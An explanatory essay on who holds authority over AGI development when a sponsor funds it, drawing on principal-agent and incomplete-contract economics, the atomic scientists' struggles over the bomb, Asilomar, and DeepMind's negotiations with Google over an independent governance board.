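# Who controls AGI development when a larger organisation takes charge, and how much say researchers keep

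## How a sponsor controls a research project, and what researchers can do about it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most intellectual work at or above the human level. Several companies are trying to build one. The people building these systems rarely own them, and they depend on others for money, computing power and permission to operate. A sponsor is whoever supplies these, such as a parent company, an outside investor, an owner of data centres or a government. The developer is the organisation whose staff build the system. It may be an independent firm or a division of the sponsor. Deployment means putting a model to use, whether inside the developer or with customers and the public.

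Suppose a team has built a system close to AGI, and the sponsor, which has spent billions on it, wants to deploy it. If the team opposes deployment because it has seen behaviour in testing that it cannot explain, who decides?

The legal right to decide comes from a charter, a contract or a statute, and the research team seldom holds it. Researchers may still have influence, because whoever holds the right may not understand the test results, may need the same researchers for the next model, or may fear what they would tell a newspaper. Economists call it a principal–agent problem when one party relies on another that has its own aims, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has treated the sponsor and the developer of an advanced AI system as an example.

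### The means on each side

A sponsor can draw on the following:

- Ownership and votes: the owner of the trained model and the machines decides how to use them wherever no contract settles the matter, and shareholders with enough votes can approve a merger or change the charter.
- Appointment of directors: the board hires and dismisses the chief executive, so whoever chooses the board can replace a management that will not deploy.
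- Money: a sponsor that pays in instalments can withhold the next one.
- Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run models: its supplier can ration it or give it to a more obliging team.
- Intellectual property and employment contracts: researchers commonly sign their inventions over to the employer, so those who leave go without the code and the model, and a non-compete clause, where courts enforce one, keeps them from rebuilding it for a rival.
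- Legal compulsion: a government can license, classify, requisition or forbid, and can punish those who disobey.

Only some of these can force a deployment. A sponsor that cuts off money or chips can stop a project or punish a team, but to release a model against the team's wishes it needs the model itself and people able and willing to run it. Ownership gives it the model. The people it has to persuade or replace, and they have means of their own:

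- Scarce knowledge: few people know how to train such a system or why it misbehaves, and a sponsor that cannot replace them has to bargain.
- Refusal: staff decline a particular piece of work, such as preparing the release, and keep their jobs for as long as the employer puts up with it.
- Resignation: they leave, and take with them whatever is in their heads.
- Collective action: many refuse or resign at once, so that the employer cannot deal with them one by one.
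- Publicity: they tell customers, voters and future recruits what the sponsor is doing.
- Whistleblowing: they report it to a regulator, a court or a legislature, sometimes with legal protection against dismissal.

The usual terms for such choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People whose organisation is getting worse can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty keeps them from leaving at once, which gives voice time to work. Resignation is exit, a petition or a refusal is voice, and whistleblowing takes voice to outsiders. Managers listen more readily to complaints from people who might leave, but if a laboratory's most worried staff all leave, nobody inside is left to object.

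Hirschman's terms need some care when applied to a workplace. *Hirschman and Voice*, a chapter on their use in the study of employment, warns that employees have a fundamentally different relationship to a firm than its customers do, and that anyone applying the terms to employees has to pay more attention to power. Unlike a shop dealing with a customer, an employer can dismiss a researcher who complains.

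Researchers' threat to resign carries the most weight while the system is incomplete. If they resign after training has finished, they leave the model behind, and the sponsor can still deploy it.

### Formal and real authority

A sponsor with the legal right to decide may still defer to its research team because it knows too little to overrule the team's choices. Aghion and Tirole (1997) model this in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, defining formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate's choice, but will not do so if the subordinate knows far more and their goals do not differ much.

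In the model, a principal (here the sponsor) and an agent (the team) face at least three possible projects and can carry out one or none. The projects look alike at first, so each side puts effort into learning their payoffs. The sponsor learns every project's payoffs with probability E, and the team does with probability e. Otherwise, each side learns nothing. If the team learns the payoffs, it recommends a project. If the sponsor knows them too, it picks its own favourite, whatever the team recommended. If only the team knows them, the sponsor accepts the recommendation instead of choosing for itself, because at least one project would be very bad for it and it cannot tell which. If only the sponsor knows them, it again picks its favourite, and if neither side does, they carry out no project.

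The team's choice therefore prevails when the team knows the payoffs and the sponsor does not, which has probability (1 − E)e. Take e = 0.7 and suppose that the two sides want different projects:

| Outcome | E = 0.2 | E = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's project goes ahead | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Team's project goes ahead | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| No project | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Team's project, if the team held the formal right | 0.70 | 0.70 |

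The sponsor has the same legal powers in the first three rows of both columns, but how much it knows differs. That difference alone reduces how often the team wins from more than half the time to one time in seven.

Comparing the second row with the last shows that a formal right of its own would raise the team's chances by 0.14 under an ignorant sponsor and by 0.56 under a knowledgeable one. The gain is always E × e, the probability that both sides know the payoffs, because, as Aghion and Tirole note, authority over a decision matters only then. A formal veto therefore does little for researchers whose sponsor cannot follow their work, since they mostly get their way without it, but a great deal for those whose sponsor can.

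Holding e at 0.7 overstates the team's influence, however, because a team puts in less effort when a sponsor looks closely and will probably overrule it. In the model, the team increases its effort until the marginal cost equals (1 − E)b, where b is what it gains from its favourite project. If, for illustration, marginal cost rises in proportion to e, a team that reaches an e of 0.7 when E is 0.2 reaches only 0.175 when E is 0.8, and its choice then prevails with probability 0.035. The loss of initiative also hurts the sponsor, which gives it a reason to look less closely.

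The sponsor investigates possible projects up to the point where its marginal cost of doing so equals (1 − αe)B, where B is the profit from its favourite project and α is the fraction of B that the team's favourite would bring it. It therefore investigates harder when more money is at stake and when the team's aims suit it less. Both conditions seem likely to hold as a system nears AGI and the team turns against deploying it. The sponsor would then probably bring in its own experts, and the team's real authority would probably shrink at about the time the team most wants to use it.

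Other circumstances weaken a sponsor's control. A superior with too many subordinates to watch loses effective control over each. Owners who share the profit may each leave the checking to the others. A superior may also build a reputation for intervening only in important matters, which encourages initiative, but this wouldn't help a team in a dispute over AGI, which is presumably its sponsor's most important matter. Urgency makes a superior more likely to approve a proposal without much study, because investigation delays the profit, but this helps only a team with a product to offer, not one that proposes waiting.

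On this account, a principal gives subordinates the formal right to decide mainly when the decision matters little to the principal and a lot to the subordinates. Researchers should therefore find it easier to get a contractual say over what they study than over what the company releases.

Aghion and Tirole also ask when a subordinate will share what it knows early on, which would make the superior's own investigation easier. Let β be the fraction of b that the team still enjoys when the sponsor's favourite goes ahead. The team gains from a better-informed sponsor only if β is greater than e. If e is 0.7, a team that expects to keep half its benefit (β = 0.5) does better to say nothing. In the basic model, a team with the formal right to decide has no such reason to stay silent, because the sponsor cannot use the information against it. A sponsor that insists on making the final decision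 may therefore hear less about the risks from the people who understand them.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Nobody can describe the projects in a contract beforehand, and each side learns either everything about them or nothing. The team earns a fixed wage and does not respond to money. In an extension that drops this assumption, better-paid subordinates gain real authority because they are more likely to have a project to recommend and the superior has less reason to investigate. Each side also prefers the other's favourite project to no project, so the basic model needs no option to quit.

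That last assumption fails in the dispute over AGI, because the team would prefer no deployment to the sponsor's deployment. Aghion and Tirole say that a right to quit emerges naturally once the principal's choice can impose a substantial loss on the agent, so resignation becomes relevant again. A second difficulty is that, in the model, a principal who has investigated successfully is always right about the payoffs. A real sponsor may be confident but mistaken, and it will still overrule the team.

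### What contracts leave to the owner

Researchers who foresee all this might ask for a written promise, as DeepMind's founders did with a safety agreement when Google bought their London laboratory in 2014. What such a promise can achieve depends on what its drafters can foresee. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed the standard theory in two papers of 1986 and 1990, and Hart retells it in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017). Actual contracts are incomplete, meaning that they are ambiguous and leave out important things. Somebody must decide what to do about the omissions, and the right to decide is called the residual control right. In this theory, owning an asset means holding that right.

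Hart's example is a power plant that is built next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities and the two sides cannot easily define purity beforehand, so the contract leaves it undefined. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and the contract allows the mine to supply it. The plant can pay the mine to switch, but it has no other practical supplier, so it will have to pay a lot. Economists call this a hold-up. If the plant had bought the mine beforehand, it could have told the manager which coal to dig and dismissed her if she refused. Buying the mine also has a drawback, because a manager who needs the owner's permission for every improvement has less reason to come up with any.

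Nearly every clause of an agreement about AGI has the ash problem. Suppose a sponsor promises not to deploy AGI until it is safe. At the time of signing, nobody knows which tests would establish safety, or whether a system that does most office work but no original science counts as AGI. The promise also doesn't say whether use inside the company counts as deployment. The drafters can answer some of these questions and appoint a committee to decide others, but the owner of the model decides whatever they miss. Few research teams could compensate a sponsor for giving up the profits of AGI. Hart describes a similar problem in work by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton, where a manager would gladly pay an investor not to pursue a ruthless strategy but does not have the money.

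Some contracts avoid this difficulty by transferring control when a stated event occurs. In a study of start-up financing that Hart cites, Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found contracts that gave venture capitalists voting or board control if a firm's earnings or net worth fell below a set figure. Such a clause works because anyone can check earnings in the accounts. A clause that transferred control to the researchers once a model became dangerous would need an equally clear measure of danger.

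The same theory explains where researchers keep their bargaining power. Hart says that buying the mine achieves little if its manager is indispensable, because she can demand a huge rise before she changes the coal. In an example from his work with Moore, an investor lends $100 to a project that will pay $120, and the manager promises to repay the $100. Halfway through, she threatens to leave. If the project is worth nothing without her and the two bargain as equals, she can get the debt down to $60. The investor has some protection if the project's assets have another use. A finished model that other engineers can run therefore protects a sponsor much more than an unfinished one that only its makers understand.

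Hart accepts much of a serious objection to the theory. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 that clever parties could do without ownership. Suppose the mine's manager claims that her coal costs 14 to produce, but the plant suspects it costs 10. The contract lets the plant challenge her, in which case she pays a fine to a third party and receives an offer of 12. If her true cost is 14, she refuses the offer, which clears her, and the plant must pay a fine too. If it is 10, she accepts, which exposes the lie, and the plant collects her fine. Knowing this, she tells the truth from the start, so the parties can tie the price to her real cost even though no court could observe it. Hart replies that he had seen nobody use such a scheme in eighteen years, and concludes that people who write contracts are not fully rational. According to VoxEU, an economics site, this argument turned him away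 from residual control rights in nearly all his recent work.

The objection seems weaker for AGI than for coal. The scheme requires both parties to know the true cost, and Hart notes that even small departures from common knowledge can disrupt it. If a sponsor and a team disagree about whether a model is dangerous, they do not share that knowledge, and possibly neither has it.

### Public benefit corporations and nonprofit parents

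Founders who want a mission to survive their investors can also make the owning company a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In Delaware, where many large American firms incorporate, an ordinary company's board manages the business or directs those who do, under the Delaware Code's *Board of directors* section. The Code's *Duties of directors* (2024) requires a public benefit corporation's board to balance the public purpose against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company materially affects. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) reports that Delaware's Court of Chancery held that such directors are free of the Revlon duty, which can oblige an ordinary board to seek the highest price for stockholders. The directors may therefore weigh the mission against a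 higher bid, but they need not put the mission first. A worried researcher also has little claim on them, because under the 2018 edition of *Duties of directors* they owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit.

Because so much is left to the directors' judgment, it matters who picks them. A nonprofit parent is a charity that controls a for-profit company, usually by choosing its directors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, which is a public benefit corporation. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, interprets the arrangement as giving the nonprofit the power to halt a model's release and the sole right to appoint the company's directors, but only a shared right to remove them.

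## 1939–1954: the atomic scientists and the decisions on the bomb

In early 1939, the physicists whose work on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, made the atomic bomb possible had no sponsor. They worked mostly in universities and decided for themselves what to investigate and whether to publish it. Six years later, the United States government owned their inventions, restricted whom they could talk to and was choosing cities to bomb. The government gained this control in several steps, the first of which the physicists themselves requested. Most of the steps came during the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb.

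### How control passed to the Army

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, worried about an atomic bomb before anyone knew how to make one. In 1933 he realised that an element that gave off more than one neutron for each neutron it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. He patented the idea and, according to AI Impacts, had got the British government to keep the patent secret by 1936. According to the US Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, in March 1939 Szilard at Columbia University, Enrico Fermi in the same building and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in France all found that uranium gave off about two neutrons for each one it absorbed. Fermi wanted to publish, but Szilard wanted everyone to keep quiet so that Germany would learn nothing from them.

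Leading American and British physicists agreed to hold back their papers, but Joliot-Curie refused. Henry Smyth's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, suggests that he refused because the *Physical Review* had printed a letter sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Publication continued for about another year, and the historian Spencer Weart finds that physicists' self-censorship became fairly complete only after that. The agreement was not binding, and anyone who held back a paper risked losing credit for a discovery to someone who published.

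Szilard's next experiment needed perhaps 50 tons of graphite and 5 tons of uranium, costing around $35,000. Columbia was reluctant to pay, and the Army and Navy declined. He therefore helped Albert Einstein write to President Franklin Roosevelt about the danger of a German bomb. The economist Alexander Sachs delivered the letter on 11 October 1939, and ten days later Szilard attended a meeting of a government uranium committee. The physicists could still bargain, because they held results that the government would want to keep secret. In 1940 Einstein wrote again to say that Szilard had a paper on chain reactions ready to print, and raised the question of whether to withhold it. *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding* reports that Szilard's biographer, William Lanouette, has spoken of "scientific and political blackmail" in the pair's letters.

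The physicists lost little independence by taking the first grants. They lost much more in June 1942, when, as Picker (2014) recounts, the programme moved from a civilian research agency to the War Department. General Leslie Groves of the Army's engineers took command that September, and the Army then chose the sites and contractors and set the schedule. Szilard thought scientists should lead the project. Groves thought him troublesome at best and at worst an enemy agent. In October 1942 Groves drafted a letter asking the Attorney General to intern Szilard for the rest of the war, and held it back only because Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory where Szilard worked, sent a hasty telegram. In June 1943 security officers proposed to stop watching Szilard because they had found nothing. Groves replied that one letter or phone call every three months would be enough to pass on vital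 information.

The Army did not win every dispute with the scientists. Groves planned to make the scientists at Los Alamos, the new bomb laboratory in New Mexico, military officers. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, two physicists he badly wanted, objected, and Bacher joined only on the understanding that he would resign the day the Army took over the laboratory. Groves gave way early in 1943, when he had a site but almost no staff, and the laboratory stayed civilian.

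Groves had more success in limiting what people knew. Under compartmentalisation, Army rules forbade staff to discuss anything beyond their own duties. At Compton's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, the Army ordered people to meet only in twos and threes, according to Byers (2002) in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*. John Simpson, a young physicist there, later recalled that he had no idea his senior colleagues were already discussing the consequences of the bomb. Researchers who cannot discuss their work with each other will find it hard to refuse or protest together. Compartmentalisation also took away the informational advantage over a superior that Aghion and Tirole describe, because only Groves and a few advisers saw the whole project.

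Szilard still owned rights to inventions that the government needed. On 4 December 1942, two days after Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction, a military administrator asked Szilard to file a patent on it. According to Turchetti (2006), in *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay*, Szilard first wanted to know the policy on inventions he had made before government funding began. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*, explains that Szilard hoped to use his ownership to gain more say in how the project was run. Groves told him to sign over the rights or leave. UC San Diego's exhibition of his papers, *Szilard and the Manhattan Project*, includes an August 1943 document that ended his employment until the two sides had settled the patent issue. Szilard signed because he thought he could do little good from outside the project.

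The government had already made this a general policy. Its contracts let it decide what happened to every invention made under them. Staff who left Los Alamos had to declare that they had made no unrecorded inventions, and Fermi assigned his wartime patents for a symbolic dollar. By January 1947 the project had recorded over 5,600 inventions and filed some 2,100 secret patent applications. Wellerstein says one purpose of the policy was to stop scientists and contractors from using ownership to influence atomic policy. In Hart's terms, the government had secured the residual control rights before the bomb was built.

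Scientists could still quit, and Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, did so at the end of 1944. He had joined because he feared a German bomb, and had learned that Germany was no longer trying to build one. He later recalled that security officers suspected him of spying and that he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his example could not persuade anyone. He thought many of the others stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some because they expected it to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some because they feared for their careers. Byers calls Rotblat a notable exception and points to the pressure of the work. Richard Feynman, another Los Alamos physicist, told the BBC that he was so caught up in the race to finish that he forgot to think about why he had joined.

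### The decision to use the bomb

Only the president could order an attack, so physicists who objected to one had to reach him or somebody he trusted. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr got furthest. In 1944 he urged both Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to share the technology with other countries, including the Soviet Union, as groundwork for international control. Roosevelt listened sympathetically, but Churchill was angry, and in September the two leaders signed a note rejecting the idea. Szilard tried next, with another introduction from Einstein, but Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945 with the letter unopened on his desk. His successor, Harry Truman, had Szilard sent to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State. By Szilard's account, Byrnes thought that possessing the bomb would make the Russians more manageable.

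Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had meanwhile set up the Interim Committee to advise on the use of the bomb and on atomic policy after the war. Its members included Stimson, Byrnes, officials from the Navy and State Departments and three scientists who had become administrators: Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton, Arthur's brother. Four leading physicists formed its Scientific Panel. They were Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, Arthur Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos. The panel joined the committee's meeting on 31 May. The next day, as the history *The Manhattan Project* records, the committee heard from executives of DuPont, Westinghouse and two other contractors. On Byrnes's recommendation it then agreed to advise using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Historians cited by Byers believe Byrnes saw Truman later that day and that Truman made his decision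 then.

Arthur Compton told his senior staff in Chicago about the committee on 2 June but apparently did not mention what it had decided, so they thought the question was still open. Seven of them, led by the refugee Nobel laureate James Franck and including Szilard, finished a report on 11 June, ten days after the committee had agreed on its advice.

Franck, Hughes and colleagues argued in *The Franck Report* (1945) that secrecy would not protect the American lead for long, because physicists elsewhere knew the basic facts of fission. Other countries might need three or four years to overcome the head start and eight or ten to draw level. The United States could not count on cornering the world's uranium either. Having more bombs than an enemy would give it little safety, because an attacker could destroy its main cities in a single surprise blow. They concluded that the United States would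 have to get an international agreement or else disperse the people and industry of its cities across the country.

The Franck Report then considers how the world should first learn of the bomb. If an agreement is possible, a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust it depends on, so the report recommends a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. The United States might still use the bomb on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved. If an agreement is impossible, an arms race will begin as soon as other countries see that the bomb works, so the United States should delay even a demonstration and use the time to extend its lead. Early use looks like a mistake in either case. The argument for the second case is weaker because it depends on keeping the bomb secret, and the report admits that a leak might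 start the race anyway.

They also expected officials to say that Congress and the taxpayers would want a return on their money. They answered that the country already had large stocks of poison gas, and that polls showed the public opposed using it even to shorten the war. Groves felt some pressure of this kind. According to his own note, he told the Under Secretary of War in March 1945 that any flinching from using the bomb would make a complete mess of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to go ahead.

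Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the Nuclear Museum, an aide there falsely told him that Stimson was away. Compton passed the report on with a covering memo, in which he assured Stimson that the Scientific Panel would report on the matter in a few days. Byers reads the memo as an attempt to weaken the report's effect. On 16 June, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

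Senior scientists therefore advised the government, and the panel's four members, who were among the most eminent, backed the attack. The panel and Franck's group agreed on the physics, and both disclaimed any special authority on politics. The panel described its side as more concerned with preventing war than with eliminating one weapon, whereas Franck's group wanted above all to prevent a nuclear arms race. The panel also advised telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before it was used and inviting their suggestions. Even the panel got its way only where it agreed with the Interim Committee. On 21 June the committee accepted the panel's view on use, but on the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy, it agreed only that Truman should mention at the coming Potsdam conference that a new weapon was on the way.

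Opinion in Chicago was more mixed than either document suggests. In July 1945 Compton had the laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, poll the staff, and about two-thirds of the academic personnel he approached voted. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 ballots:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing a prompt surrender at the lowest cost in American lives | 23 | 15% |
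| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

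Only 19 of the 150 ruled out military use altogether, but 127 chose something other than immediate full use. Either side could cite the result, because the most popular option left "military demonstration" undefined. It could have meant bombing an empty stretch of coast or a naval base full of people.

Szilard was gathering signatures for a petition in the same weeks. He sent an early version to colleagues at other sites with a letter, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* (Szilard, 1945), in which he wrote that people condemned Germans for not protesting against the Nazis, and that scientists on the project would have less excuse for silence. The milder final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had made the surrender terms public in detail and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral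 responsibilities first. Szilard and 69 others in Chicago signed it on 17 July, among them the physicist Eugene Wigner and an assistant director of the laboratory, along with many junior chemists and research assistants.

According to the Nuclear Museum, the petition went up through the project's own hierarchy, from Szilard to Compton to Colonel Kenneth Nichols to Groves, who sent it to Stimson's office only in August. An assistant there filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Gene Dannen, who keeps an online archive on Szilard, found two later lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the dates they left the project. He infers that officials used the lists to retaliate.

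Groves's delay may not have changed the outcome. If Truman decided on 1 June, the scientists signed the petition more than six weeks too late. Even access to the decision-makers might not have been enough. Ralph Bard, the Navy's member of the Interim Committee, wrote on 27 June that Japan should get a few days' warning, and his advice was not followed. The objectors in Chicago also had less bargaining power than Rabi and Bacher had in 1943. Byers notes that their laboratory had largely solved its main problems, which gave them time to think about politics. But by then the Army could do without them.

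### Civilian control, the hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer

After the war, scientists could resign without seeming to desert, and they could speak to newspapers and Congress. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have allowed serving officers to run atomic energy. Scientists from the project's sites, including Szilard, formed associations and lobbied against it. Congress instead passed a rival bill, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the weapons programme to an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians. The commission took over from the Army in January 1947. The scientists had raised the alarm and supplied much of the testimony, though others also wanted civilian control.

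This success counts against the strong claim that only the decision-maker can reliably affect a decision. *The scientists, the statesmen and the bomb* discusses that claim in reviewing a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis on why the atomic scientists had so little influence. The reviewer accepts a weaker version, that influence requires a good understanding of the institutions involved. In 1946 the decision was up to Congress, and the scientists learned how to influence it.

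The scientists gained less for themselves. The Act kept atomic information under strict legal secrecy and abolished private patents on weapons. Turchetti found that the commission's managers used the Act to argue that they owed inventors nothing for using earlier patents, and Fermi and his partners did not receive their $300,000 until 1953. Szilard applied to work on peaceful uses of atomic energy at the new Argonne laboratory, but Groves's lingering influence helped keep him out.

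The Act also created a General Advisory Committee of scientists and engineers to advise the commission, with Oppenheimer as its first chairman. Its main test came after the first Soviet atomic explosion in August 1949, which fell within the three or four years the Franck Report had estimated. Edward Teller, Lawrence and their allies in Congress and the military wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The committee met at the end of October, and all eight members present advised against the programme. They doubted that anyone had a workable design, feared that the effort would take materials from atomic bombs the country already knew how to make, and thought the weapon would be useful mainly for killing civilians on a vast scale. Six of them, including Oppenheimer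 and Conant, wanted the United States to promise never to build it. Fermi and Rabi wanted the country to make that promise only if the Soviet Union made a similar one.

The commission sided with the committee by three votes to two. Truman then consulted the Secretaries of State and Defense and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, who still had doubts. On 31 January 1950, in a meeting of about seven minutes, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. His advisers said they could, and he ordered the work to continue.

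No group of researchers in this history had better formal access than the committee, but Truman still rejected its advice. His question was about a rival, and the committee knew no more about that than his other advisers did. He could also find eminent physicists who disagreed with it. The committee had objected partly on the ground that the weapon might not work, and this objection became much weaker in 1951, when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked workable. Oppenheimer stopped resisting, and the United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952.

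Oppenheimer later lost his position partly because of his advice. In December 1953 the commission suspended his security clearance. Nichols, who had passed Szilard's petition to Groves in 1945 and was now the commission's general manager, signed the letter of charges, which listed Oppenheimer's old associations with Communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. It found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commissioners agreed by four to one, but they cited his character and associations and denied punishing him for an opinion. Rabi had told the board that if the commission did not want Oppenheimer's advice, it could simply stop consulting him. His consulting contract was due to expire the day after the commission's ruling, so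 the ruling did little except show other advisers what could happen to them. In 2022 the Secretary of Energy vacated it because of flaws in the process.

### Recombinant DNA, and the limits of the comparison with AI

Biologists did much better twenty years later. By 1974 they could splice genes from one organism into another, and some feared that this would produce dangerous microbes. That July, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows they did. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety precautions for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of the research, turned their recommendations into binding guidelines for its grant-holders in June 1976.

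Szilard had asked for something similar in 1939, but the effort failed when someone first refused. Berg's group was working in peacetime, and its main sponsor had no product waiting and lost little by a delay. The sponsor could also enforce the rules on most American laboratories by withholding grants. The biologists were asking for conditions on their own experiments and did not need to stop a government from using something it already had.

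Like the Army in 1945, a company building AGI has spent a great deal on a product it wants to use. But AI researchers have more leverage when they threaten to leave, because they can join a competitor or start one, whereas a physicist who left Los Alamos had nowhere else to do the work. Competition also makes a pause harder to hold, because one refusal can end it, as Joliot-Curie's did. Unlike the physicists, many AI researchers hold shares in their employer, and deployment may make them rich. A company can sue or dismiss a researcher who talks, but it cannot classify the research or propose to intern anyone, although a government-led AI project on the Manhattan model could bring those powers back.

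The disputes may also differ in substance. Franck's group and the Scientific Panel largely agreed on what the bomb would do to a city but disagreed about policy, where neither could claim to know best. A research team that opposes releasing an AI system may disagree with its sponsor about what the system will do. The team probably knows more about that than the sponsor does, so if the sponsor believes the team, its advice ought to carry more weight than Franck's did.

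## 2014–2026: DeepMind's attempts to limit Google's control

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, who founded DeepMind in London in 2010, tried to settle who would control AGI long before anyone could build it. They obtained a safety agreement when Google bought the company in January 2014, and spent much of the next seven years trying to get something stronger. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) gives the fullest account of those negotiations. Mallaby talked to Hassabis for more than thirty hours and also drew on Suleyman, who had fallen out with Hassabis. The account rests largely on participants' memories, and both men had wanted a different outcome. Reports in the Economist's magazine 1843 in 2019 and in the Wall Street Journal in 2021 provide a partial check.

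### The sale and the safety agreement

Hassabis did not need to sell DeepMind. It had plenty of cash, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* in 1843 magazine, and he had sketched a plan to fund its research by designing games. But Google could offer much more money, as well as computing power. One of its founders, Larry Page, was also sympathetic and had once said that he built Google solely to found an AI company. Hodson gives the price as $600 million, while ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up* gives an estimated $650 million.

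Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms of DeepMind's sale to Google. He wanted the company to stay in London and run as a separate entity, funded by Google. He probably never had more bargaining power than in those months, because the founders still owned the company and could refuse to sell.

A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that Google and DeepMind signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drafted. It was meant to stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. If DeepMind ever created AGI, a panel called the Ethics Board would control the core technology. The same person said the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing, and another source said all three DeepMind founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

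If this is accurate, the founders had taken the most important decision away from Google before the sale went through, but the agreement may have been weaker than that. The claim about its legal strength comes from one anonymous source. The agreement also applied only to AGI, and Hodson does not report how it defined AGI or who would decide that DeepMind had built it. Hart's coal contract had the same problem with its undefined impurity. A laboratory might reach AGI through a series of products, each a little more capable than the last, and Google would own and control every one of them until somebody established that the latest was AGI. The best evidence of the agreement's weakness may be that the founders spent years asking for control of AGI, which they would have had little reason to do if they already had it securely in law.

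A safety board met in August 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, but the meeting produced no results. Musk was an early investor in DeepMind who distrusted Google's intentions. That December he helped launch OpenAI as a competitor, and he had his own dispute over control there in 2017. His case suggests why outside oversight is difficult in general. People who know enough about AI to judge a laboratory's work often have their own plans in the field, and a company will not want to show its research to a future rival. A board could use its contractual powers only if it met and Google told it what DeepMind was doing.

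### A board that Google could lose

In 2015 Google reorganised itself under a new holding company, Alphabet, which could own other companies alongside Google. This made it conceivable for DeepMind to become a separate company under Alphabet instead of remaining part of Google. Mallaby refers to the founders' effort to achieve this by its code name, Project Mario. They proposed a nine-member board to govern DeepMind, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents.

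Five votes out of nine make a majority. None of the three groups had five, and any two of them together had six. If DeepMind's members and Alphabet's members each voted as a group and disagreed, the independents would decide:

| Independents voting with DeepMind | Votes for DeepMind's position | Votes for Alphabet's position |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 0 | 3 | 6 |

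DeepMind would win whenever it persuaded two of the three independents. If each independent sides with DeepMind with probability p, regardless of the other two, DeepMind wins with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is 50% if p is 0.5 and about 78% if p is 0.7. People invited to join because they worry about AI might well lean towards the researchers in an argument over releasing AGI, so the right to choose the independents would have mattered about as much as the seats themselves.

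DeepMind's purpose in proposing the scheme was to have a board on which Google could be outvoted 6–3. As sole shareholder, Google could already overrule the laboratory on anything that no contract settled, so a board on which it always had a majority would have changed nothing. A formal right to decide would also have helped DeepMind more than most research teams. In Aghion and Tirole's model, such a right helps researchers most when the sponsor understands their work, and Google had its own large AI research group, Google Brain, that could explain DeepMind's results.

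The same vote made the scheme unacceptable to Google. Google had bought DeepMind and was paying for its losses, but under the proposal six people, three of them with no money at stake, could have stopped it from using technology that its main business might come to depend on. Alphabet's directors also answered to shareholders, and it is hard to see how they would have justified giving up that control. A founder of DeepMind might reply that no single company ought to decide how such technology is used.

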